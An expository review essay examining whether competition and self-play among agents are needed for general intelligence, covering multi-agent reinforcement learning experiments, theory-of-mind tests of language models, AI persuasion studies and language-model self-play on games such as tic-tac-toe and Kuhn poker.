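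Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, tested a training method that keeps resources scarce by letting successful groups grow. They were inspired by the spread of humans out of Africa into deserts and the Arctic, which they attribute partly to growing populations competing for food. Their agents live on simulated islands, and all members of a species share one network. A larger share of each species goes to the islands where it does well.

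In one of their games, the agents are young clams that can swim until they choose to settle, then stay put and collect food for the rest of the game's 250 steps. Richer feeding grounds lie more than ten steps away, out of view. If an ordinary spot yields 1 point a step and a rich one yields 3, settling at an ordinary spot earns 249 points at step 1 but only 230 at step 20. Settling at a rich spot at step 20 would earn 690. Each step of delay at ordinary spots lowers the score by a point, so an agent that learns from small changes in its behaviour learns to settle at once and never discovers the richer grounds.

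Crowding changes this, because clams that touch each other collect no food. As the starting area fills up, swimming further becomes more rewarding than settling there. Leibo and colleagues report that such pressure drives agents to explore places they would not otherwise go. This advantage of competition over solitary learning doesn't depend on a clever opponent, since the clams can find free space without working out what other clams are thinking.

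Competition can also destroy what the agents are competing for. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) had agents gather apples that grew back only if other apples remained nearby. At first the agents were too clumsy to do much damage. As they got better at gathering, they depleted the apples and everyone's score fell. Later they learned to temporarily remove rivals from the game, which left fewer gatherers and let the apples recover. On maps with easily defended territories, some agents kept others out, and scores became more unequal. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) notes that groups of self-interested learners generally can't avoid depleting a shared resource without some added protection against exploiters, such as punishment or reputation.

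Neural MMO, which Joseph Suarez and colleagues released in 2019, had the largest population of these worlds. Up to 128 agents at a time searched for food and water and could attack each other. Agents trained in larger populations explored more of the map and outperformed agents from smaller ones when the researchers placed them in the same world. Groups that did not share a network spread into different areas to avoid competing. In the 2023 version, the developers sought generality from varied tasks as well as from a large population. They added a wide range of tasks and challenged other researchers to train agents that could handle tasks, maps and opponents they had never seen.

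### Whether the agents modelled each other

A seeker that waits outside a shelter may have worked out that the hider believes it is safe to come out, or it may just have learned that waiting outside shelters works. Both kinds of seeker behave identically in familiar games. To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations in which they would act differently or look inside the seeker's network for a representation of the hider's beliefs, and the hide-and-seek paper reports neither test.

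Stooke and colleagues examined their network and found that it represented whether the agent was holding an object and whether it had reached its goal, which are both facts about the agent's own situation. The agents' play gave some clues about how they responded to other players. In a three-dimensional version of rock-paper-scissors, a player scored by holding a sphere, unless the opponent held one of the colour that beat it. The opponent always went for yellow. An earlier agent picked spheres more or less at random, while the final one noticed the opponent's yellow sphere and stole it. But the final agent did not deliberately pick up purple, which beats yellow, so it had found a useful response without using the prediction that the opponent would go for yellow.

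The agent failed more clearly at another task, in which a second player always followed it and it could score only by leading that player onto a red floor. It never did so without practice on the task, which Stooke and colleagues attributed to a lack of theory of mind. After half an hour of practice it succeeded consistently, but it could have learned to walk to the red floor without forming any idea of what its follower wanted.

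The clearest evidence that such agents represent each other's goals comes from a cooperative task. In 2018 Tambet Matiisen and colleagues trained agents to spread out over several landmarks, then used a simple probe to predict from one agent's internal activity which landmark each of the other agents would end up at. The probe worked, but the agents had also developed fixed preferences for certain landmarks, which made them worse at working with unfamiliar partners.

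It is harder to show that a network represents others' beliefs than that it represents their goals. In the same year, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to watch simulated agents and predict what they would do, with no stake in the outcome itself. It learned to predict that an agent would act on a false belief when something had changed out of the agent's sight, as in a well-known test given to young children. These two results suggest that cooperation and plain prediction can each produce part of a theory of mind. None of the competitive experiments above showed that agents represented a rival's beliefs.

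### How self-play goes wrong

Self-play in StarCraft can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. An early attack beats a player who has spent everything on the economy, solid defences beat an early attack, and a strong economy eventually beats a player who spent too much on defences. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league that included its earlier versions and opponents trained only to find weaknesses.

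Varied tasks may help too. Stooke and colleagues took 13 versions of their XLand agent from successive points in training and had each pair play hide-and-seek in 1,000 worlds. Later versions kept improving at both hiding and seeking, and showed no sign of forgetting how to beat older strategies. They had never practised that exact game or played against each other, so the improvement must have come from other games.

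Self-play can also leave weaknesses that a stronger conventional opponent might not find. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the best Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, even though human amateurs could easily beat the adversary. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of its groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

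KataGo had practised against opponents that played like itself and seldom set such a trap, so it became skilled without fully understanding when stones are safe, one of the first things a beginner learns. A person who lost this way would probably watch for rings in the next game, but a network with frozen parameters loses the same way again. Extra training on such positions did not fix the problem. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

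A third failure appears when agents trained among themselves play with agents trained differently. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players form and break alliances as they try to conquer Europe. In a version without conversation, they can signal their intentions only through their moves. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained agents to play this version without using any human games. Agents trained the same way reached a superhuman level in a two-player variant, but in the full game the agents' strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on records of human play.

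The number of players explains the difference. As in the guessing game with numbers from 0 to 100, an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing against several players who may not follow it. With seven players there can be many equilibria, and a strategy that suits one may do badly in another, just as driving on the left is safe only where everyone else does it. Agents that have played only each other may settle on conventions that no human follows, and more self-play only makes them better at those conventions. In 2022 Bakhtin's group trained new agents that also had to stay close to human moves, which they learned from records of human play rather than from competing. One of these agents came first in the ratings of a tournament with 62 people.

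Self-play can avoid this failure. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained simulated drivers over 1.6 billion kilometres in traffic made up of copies of themselves. The system had seen no human driving, yet it outperformed earlier systems in tests based on recorded human traffic. Driving probably leaves less room for strange conventions than Diplomacy does, because drivers have to follow roads and avoid collisions. The drivers had to handle a much wider variety of situations than the agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek, but they still became expert at only one activity.

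### Whether the experiments were too small

Defenders of competition can object that nobody has tested it fairly. OpenAI's standard hide-and-seek network had 1.6 million parameters, while GPT-3 had about 100,000 times as many, and its simulated world contained little besides boxes, ramps and walls. Text prediction did not look like a route to general intelligence at that size either. Scale also mattered in training, which failed when the agents learned from too few examples at a time. AdA had up to 533 million parameters, and DeepMind believed it was the largest model trained from scratch by reinforcement learning at the time, but its main version did not interact with other agents.

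A larger network alone would not remove the limit that Go revealed, because the world would still contain nothing new to learn. A fair test would require building a world as rich as the one people write about, with enough rivals to keep it changing. Researchers seem to have found an easier way to start, using agents built on language models, which have already learned a great deal about the world and the people in it before they compete. Most of the 2025 and 2026 entries in Gwern's *'MARL' directory*, a bibliography of research on multi-agent reinforcement learning, are studies of language models.

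## Whether text-trained models already model other minds

Training on text may push a model to learn about other minds, because it may have to work out what an author believes to predict the next sentence. This would weaken the case for competition, which assumes that agents seldom learn to model other minds unless rivals force them to. Psychologists' tests for theory of mind are one way to check whether text-trained models have learned to do so.

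### What writing reveals about the writer

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the observation that people write to achieve something, and that what they write depends on what they believe and want. A language model is trained only on the resulting text. But if a text begins by claiming that there is good evidence that rutabagas are sentient, the model has to predict what else someone who makes that claim would believe in order to continue the text plausibly. It has to do this even though hardly anyone holds that view and the training text may never mention it.

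Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia in which each article was a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small LSTM on 10,000 articles without labels showing who had written what. At the fifth token of a new article, a simple probe of the network's internal activity identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it wrote like that type 89% of the time.

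The encyclopedia contradicts itself, so the network could not have learned one consistent set of beliefs from it. It learned to recognise types of author because the same author wrote both the first few statements and the rest.

Something similar happens with text by real people. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. One unit came to indicate whether the reviewer liked the product, and it agreed with the ratings 92% of the time. Setting the unit by hand made the network write praise or complaints. In 2022 Stephanie Lin and colleagues asked language models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained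 conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away the answers, so the models had evidently learned something about what different sorts of people say.

In 2021, Belinda Li and colleagues used text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory work to look for something more detailed than whether someone likes a product. By probing a model's internal activity, they could read the state of each object with up to 97% accuracy. When they changed a model's record of a beaker from full to empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour the beaker out. Andreas counts this record as a representation of belief, because it is what a person doing the experiment would take to be true. But it describes the situation itself, and to follow a mistaken character, a model also needs a record of what that character thinks the situation is.

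Andreas says these results cover only narrow parts of an agent's mind, and he gives several reasons to expect current methods to fall short. He sees training on text as a head start for later training through interaction, which would otherwise take as long as raising a child. If he is right, scaling on text alone is not enough for general intelligence, but the interaction he has in mind need not be competitive.

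One objection to his argument is that describing minds is different from dealing with them. A model can learn from a novel how a swindler talks to his victim, but training rewards it for predicting the swindler's next words, whether or not the victim falls for them. There is some evidence that the two skills conflict. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models tuned to interact with users predicted text worse than the base models they came from, and that further training on prediction did not fully reverse the loss. This suggests that predicting well and acting well are separate skills, though it doesn't show that a base model lacks a usable understanding of other people.

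### The false-belief test

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story about someone who has a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and while she is gone someone moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, and a child who says "the box" has confused what Sally believes with what is true. In another version, a woman finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the child has to say what the woman thinks is inside.

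In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass such tests. The review *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) says that he compared 11 models with children on both kinds of story, and that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the models could not have memorised the answers, because a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of training on language, which is what we would expect from Andreas's argument.

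Tomer Ullman replied the same year by making small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag of popcorn is transparent, so the woman can see what is in it and the label no longer misleads her. GPT-3.5 passed the original stories, but in many of the altered ones it answered as if the character were still mistaken. It may have learned that characters in such stories believe the label. *ToMBench* (2024) compares the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

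*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts Kosinski's reply that Ullman had picked two of the forty original tasks and written eight variations that an older model failed. That is a fair complaint about the sample size, but even a few failures of this kind show that a correct answer to the standard story proves little by itself.

In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human participants on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 matched them on false beliefs and did better at understanding irony and other non-literal speech. The model therefore probably hadn't just learned a trick for one kind of story, though it might have learned many such tricks. Another study found that GPT-4 could pass the standard second-order test, which concerns what one character thinks another believes, but that large models sometimes failed when the researchers reworded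 it.

Researchers have since made the tests harder. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance. In another, models playing a role had to state their thoughts before each line they spoke. Even strong models did worse than people, especially on false beliefs.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o reasoned consistently about minds, even if not as people do. Someone who predicts that Sally will look for her marble in the basket because she thinks it is there should also be able to infer, from seeing her look there, that she probably thinks the basket holds the marble. GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of what people would do often didn't match its inferences about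 what they were thinking. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's social skill does not come from a consistent theory of mind.

GPT-4o's failures are good evidence that a model can do well on the standard tests without a consistent theory of mind. They are weak evidence about how much a model could learn from text, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the leading models of late 2026 reason much better.

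### Acting on a prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) make a different criticism in *Position*, that most of these tests only check whether a model can predict what someone else will do. They found that language models often don't use their predictions of a rival's move, though we take it for granted that a person would.

In one experiment, open models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Always answering with the winning move would have earned one point per round. The base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters predicted its opponent's move correctly 97% of the time, but its score fell 0.97 points per round short of that maximum, about as bad as choosing at random. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs fell short by only 0.08 points per round.

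In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play all three moves equally often, but this misses an easy win against an opponent that never changes. At every size tested, versions of Llama 2 tuned for conversation made slightly worse predictions than the base models but chose slightly better moves. This fits the conflict between predicting and acting that *Predicting vs. Acting* describes.

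However, the failure may have little to do with modelling other minds. When the researchers told the newer Llama 3 70B which move its opponent was about to make, it still fell short by 0.24 points a round. A player with that information needs only the rules of rock-paper-scissors, not a theory of mind. The model seems to have had trouble using what it knew, especially as the record of past rounds grew longer.

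A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning had much less difficulty, falling short by only 0.07 points a round, slightly better than the simple program. R1 had learned to reason mainly by practising on checkable problems without opponents, so this improvement probably did not require competition. But when asked to predict its opponent's next move, the imitating model was right only 64% of the time. A model can therefore act well on a pattern it fails to state. The reverse is also possible, since Llama 2 stated a pattern but failed to use it.

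The same model did badly in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that played tit-for-tat, repeating the model's previous move. A player who notices this pattern can easily win by choosing the move that beats their own last one. The model fell short by 0.91 points a round, compared with 0.22 for the simple program. The opponent's behaviour depended on the model's own, as a real rival's does, and practice on solitary problems had not prepared the model for that. The weakness did not extend to a game about coordinating with a partner, where the model did better than the simple program with both fixed and tit-for-tat partners.

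Elif Akata and colleagues had studied language models in repeated games in 2023, including games the models played with each other. One was the coordination game just mentioned, known as Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 could predict the choices of a partner who took turns, but it adapted to them only when the prompt made it predict the partner's choice before making its own. Riemer and colleagues tried the same kind of prompt on open models and found that it often helped but left a large gap. They preferred simple, unusual opponents to games between models because two language models tend to produce sequences of moves that resemble their training text, which makes such games a weaker test.

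### A study of 41 models

If text prediction teaches models about other minds, larger models with more training should understand them better. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence*, argue that improvement on ordinary tests does not reliably lead to better understanding of other minds. They tested 41 open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's LLaMA families, released between 2023 and 2025, with 0.5 to 235 billion parameters.

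Four of the seven tests cover mathematics, programming and academic knowledge, which don't require dealing with anyone else. Two cover understanding other people: ToMBench, with 2,860 questions about mental states, and EmoBench, with 400 about emotions. The last test has 198 questions from four games in which players must coordinate. It checks whether a model understands the game, can reason about its partner and can choose a good joint plan.

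Hu and colleagues mainly compared newer and older models of about the same size. The table shows two of these comparisons and two between small and large models of the same generation. Each score is an average of the accuracies they report, and a perfect score is 1.

| Comparison | Ordinary tests | Understanding others | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model: Qwen 7B to Qwen3 8B | 0.23 to 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.55 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
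| Newer model: Qwen 72B to Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 to 0.71 | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Larger model: Qwen 7B to Qwen 72B | 0.23 to 0.42 | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.28 to 0.39 |
| Larger model: Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 32B | 0.33 to 0.71 | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.32 to 0.54 |

Among models with about 8 billion parameters, newer ones did much better than older ones on ordinary single-agent tests, modestly better at understanding others, and hardly any better at coordination. Hu and colleagues conclude that strong single-agent abilities will not by themselves produce strong multi-agent intelligence, and that developers will have to train for it.

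However, their own scores show that size helped. In the first Qwen generation, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters improved understanding of others more than all the later generations did at 8 billion, and it also improved coordination. Understanding of others improved about 70% as much as performance on ordinary tests when models got larger, but less than a third as much when 8-billion-parameter models got newer.

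Comparing generations is a poor way to measure the effect of scale, because a newer generation also differs in its training text, its methods and its developers' priorities. The 8-billion-parameter models gained most in mathematics, where accuracy on one test rose from 12% to 81%. Training on mathematics and code could produce that pattern even if models could still learn more about people from text. All the models had also been trained further to follow instructions, so none of them shows what text prediction achieves alone.

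The evidence on coordination is less clear than Hu and colleagues suggest. They report little or no upward trend among models of about 72 billion parameters, but the scores they list rise from 0.39 to 0.52 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.50 for LLaMA, with a dip along the way. Scores are erratic at smaller sizes. Qwen3 4B scored 0.47, while the model twice its size scored only 0.35, so one weak result partly explains the flat trend at 8 billion parameters.

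The conclusion is most convincing for joint planning, the part of the coordination test where a model must choose what to do with its partner. None of the 41 models answered more than 36% of these questions correctly, and the best score came from a Qwen2 model, two generations before Qwen3. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, averaged about 0.8 on the ordinary tests but answered only a third of the joint-planning questions correctly.

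Still, the study by Hu and colleagues does not directly support the claim that competition is needed. It includes no models trained through competition, so it cannot show that such training would have worked better, and its games reward cooperation. Hu and colleagues suggest training populations of varied models with one another, but they did not try it. They also did not test any of the leading closed models, which might have done better.

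### Winning an argument

Persuasion looks like a harder test of theory of mind, because it means changing what another person thinks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 written conversations, most about British policy. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and their human rivals ranged from ordinary people to champion debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

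People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, ordinary people by 4.7, and the AI systems by about 14. No individual human did as well as the AI average. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude by 21. The effects on opinion mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect was still detectable, at about 2 points, but the humans' was not.

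Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions studying how it had beaten them. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for almost 90% of the differences in persuasiveness, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

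Even when slowed down, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with four or five for the coached debaters, who were just as persuasive. The debaters may have chosen claims that suited the listener, or each additional claim may add less than the one before.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader can fail by revealing too much. The persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals about, for example, AI policy. Each proposal affects safety, the speed of development and public trust, but the target knows only some of these effects. The target will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular missing facts, but a different one if it learns everything. In half the games the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted, and in the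 other half it had to find out by asking.

The persuaders' first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked and changed its position only when the facts justified it. Later targets were people, some with preferences that the researchers had assigned and others with their own. The table shows how often humans and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, persuaded their targets.

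| Target | What the target knows and wants | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with assigned preferences | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| Person with their own preferences | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out the program's knowledge and preferences, it did no better than a persuader revealing facts at random. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed twice as many facts. But when o3 was given this information, it used it much better than people did, so its weakness was in finding out about the other mind. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning or the program's unnatural way of talking could also explain the result. o3 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

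The weakness mattered much less with human targets. In the games with assigned preferences, o3 asked people fewer than one question every two games when their knowledge and wishes were hidden, yet it persuaded about half of them. The same messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People volunteer information, and they may go along with a persuader when they have nothing to lose. People playing with their own preferences can also change their minds about what matters. With human targets whose preferences were hidden, o3 had clearly caught up, though its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

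Persuading someone in conversation therefore seems to require less modelling of that person than one might expect. A persuader needs a general idea of what matters to people, which a model can get from text, but can often succeed without learning what the listener believes. The human persuaders in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues seem to have gained little from trying to learn this. They reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

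## What language models gain from playing against each other

The most direct way to test what competition adds to training on text is to have a trained language model play against itself. If it then reasons better about subjects that weren't in the games, competing must have helped. It is harder to tell whether the opponent mattered or whether any suitable practice would have worked as well.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained several small language models on three two-player games, which they described to the models in text:

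- Tic-tac-toe.
- Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and can bet, call or fold without seeing the other's.
- Simple Negotiation, in which players trade goods such as wheat and gold that are worth different amounts to each of them.

A single model plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which player it is. On each turn it writes its reasoning and then its move. The winner scores 1 and the loser −1, and training makes the winner's text more probable and the loser's less. Because the two players share parameters, the opponent gets better whenever the model does.

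The method also subtracts each side's average score from its results, to correct for one side having an easier game. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the first player at tic-tac-toe wins 60% of the time and loses 40%, for an average of 0.2. A win for that player then counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. The second player averages −0.2, so a win counts as 1.2 and a loss as −0.8. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

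### What the players gained

After 400 training steps, Liu and colleagues gave the models six mathematics tests and two tests of science and general academic knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The table shows average scores on the eight tests, in percent.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
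|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play improved every model, although it included no mathematics problems. For the smallest model, imitation produced more than half the gain, but doubling the number of games to imitate added nothing. Repeating the main experiment with three random seeds gave nearly the same averages, so the advantage over imitation did not come from one lucky run.

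Liu and colleagues think the games taught habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. For example, a poker player who holds the jack and faces a bet can work out that calling will lose two chips and folding only one. Late in training, the model went through the possible cases one by one in 72% of its poker games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. However, the model may have already learned these habits from text, and playing may only have made it use them more often.

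Some of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required form. Before training, the games lasted 1.7 moves on average. Winning at tic-tac-toe takes at least five moves, so invalid moves probably ended many of the games. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 0.2% of games at Pig Dice, which was not in the training set. After self-play it won 99.8%, but an instruction-tuned model without this training won 97.6%. Across the six games in that comparison, the self-play model won 59.5% and the instruction-tuned model won 57.6%.

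Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, reran the published code on Qwen3-4B-Base and got a smaller gain. The average score on the same eight tests rose from 33.1 before training to 37.5 after it, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the original experiment. Half of the smaller gain came from a single mathematics test, and the score on another fell from 50% to 45%. Their runs took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with about 200 in the original, which may explain much of the difference.

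Feng and colleagues then had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning during the games. It gave high marks for general methods, such as listing the cases and calculating expected values, and low marks for rules of thumb like "King beats Queen". Adding these grades to the reward raised the average to 43.3. The opponent was still a copy of the model, so the further improvement came from the grader.

### Rivals and problem-setters

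Other forms of self-play differ in how much real rivalry they involve. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) introduced SPAG, a method that uses a word game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it without realising. The defender wins by working out the word first. The model began by imitating GPT-4's play and then played against itself, and its reasoning improved on other tests. The players are real rivals, and the attacker has to keep track of what the defender suspects. Tic-tac-toe requires much less of this, because everything a player needs to know is on the board.

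In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one role, the proposer, invents programming problems, and the other, the solver, tries to solve them. The proposer writes a short program with an input, and a computer runs it to check that it works and always gives the same result. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The proposer's reward rises as the solver's success rate falls, except that a problem the solver never solves earns zero. A problem solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved in all eight earns zero.

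The proposer therefore has to judge what the solver can manage, but gains nothing if the solver always fails. The solver only has to understand the program, regardless of who wrote it or why. This gives the model a supply of problems at the right level without the rivalry that the necessity claim requires.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) treats instruction following as a competitive game. One role writes instructions that the other will find hard, and the other tries to respond well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved without any added data, and it improved more than it did with the data-based methods used for comparison. The two roles have opposing goals, but the one that answers can do well by following each instruction without predicting what its rival will do next.

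### Whether the opponent deserves the credit

Liu and colleagues argue that the opponent has to keep improving. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent, the model's average score on the eight tests fell from 34.0 to 33.4 against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and to 29.6 against Mistral Small 3. Self-play on the same game raised it to 43.4.

These opponents were badly matched to the model, though. Early in training it lost every game to Gemini, which left it little to learn from, and by the end it won 62.5% of games. In self-play, it won about half its games throughout. The comparison is good evidence that well-matched practice helps, but DeepMind's AdA agent, which trained alone, showed that practice can be well matched without an opponent.

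The most informative comparison in *SPIRAL* is between training a model on competitive games and training the same base model on 12,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The model averaged 46.0 across eight tests after the mathematics training and 44.5 after the games. Six of the tests were in mathematics, which may have favored the mathematics training, but the results were also close on the other two, where mathematics training raised the average from 39% to 50% and games raised it to 49%. Practice without an opponent therefore transferred to other subjects about as well as competition did.

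Playing the games after the mathematics practice raised the overall average to 48.1, so competition may teach something that the practice does not. To show this, Liu and colleagues would also have needed to test whether the same amount of extra training on problems without an opponent raised the average as much.

Cooperation may work as well as competition. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players share a score and see each other's cards but not their own. The average score on seven reasoning tests rose from 60.7 to 63.5 after tic-tac-toe, 61.4 after poker and 62.1 after Hanabi. The differences between the games are too small to rank them reliably, but the results give no sign that players need to compete.

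A model can learn to play against others without playing full games in training. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that practised choosing single moves in a board game. When it played whole games, it never forfeited by making an invalid move, whereas the untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games. It still lost 84 of its 154 games, all to stronger models. The experiment measured only skill at the game, so it doesn't show whether practising single moves would help with mathematics as much as self-play did.

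To credit the opponent, researchers would have to compare self-play with solitary tasks that are equally difficult and use the same computing power. They could turn the games into puzzles, for example by showing a tic-tac-toe position and asking for the best move, or by stating how often a poker player bluffs and asking whether to call. A program could then choose puzzles that the model solves about half the time. If the puzzles improved mathematics as much as self-play did, the opponent would have been useful only as a source of suitable problems. The existing studies have parts of this design:

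| Study | Comparison that removes the rival | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics practice, and imitation of recorded games | Qwen and Llama families |
| Yuan and colleagues | A cooperative game | Qwen3-4B |
| *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* | Two word-guessing games without an adversary | LLaMA-2-7B among others |
| Kuba and colleagues | Training on existing data | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
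| Feng and colleagues | Only the untrained model | Qwen3-4B |

Liu and colleagues come closest to matching the amount of data, with 51,200 samples for self-play and 52,000 games in the larger imitation set. The two methods may still have used different amounts of computing power, and the mathematics problems were not matched to the games in difficulty.

### When random rewards help

Researchers also need to test several families of models, because some models improve even when rewards don't depend on their answers. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters of the 29.1 points it gained with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME,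 a math contest newer than the model.

*Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations. The first is that clipping, a rule that limits how far a single update can change a token's probability, may favour what the model already tends to do. This Qwen model tends to solve problems in the style of computer code, which works well. The second is that the model's pre-training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that stronger models benefit whatever their family. Researchers have also found gains outside Qwen and think clipping has too small an effect to explain them.

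The prompt can also affect results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen-Math's scores depend heavily on the prompt's format, so an unsuitable prompt can make the untrained model look worse than it is. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model trained with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The proposed explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

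Liu and colleagues used different Qwen models, but their results raise the same concern. The two Qwen3 base models gained about 10 points each, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2. Octothinker, a version of Llama with further training, gained 8, so the larger gains are not limited to Qwen. The size of the gain may depend on how much mathematical ability a model already has but seldom uses.

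Liu and colleagues answer that training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse. But games against a random player still reward good moves, so this differs from giving rewards at random. A closer test would keep the self-play but decide by coin toss which player gets the reward for winning. If the mathematics scores still rose, competition could not be the reason.

### Whether playing improves opponent models

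Higher mathematics scores and more wins in games don't show that a model has become better at understanding rivals. After self-play, Liu and colleagues' model won 84% of its games of Truth and Deception, in which one player knows a fact and tries to mislead the other, compared with 50% for the base model. The trained model may have learned to judge what its opponent believed, or just to hold a more persuasive conversation.

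*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) introduces a game that separates these possibilities. In each of 50 rounds, a hider and a seeker choose one of two actions. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. The language model plays against programs, some of which reason about what the other player expects. Xie and colleagues know each program's beliefs and the probability of its next move, so they can check whether the model predicts these correctly as well as whether it wins.

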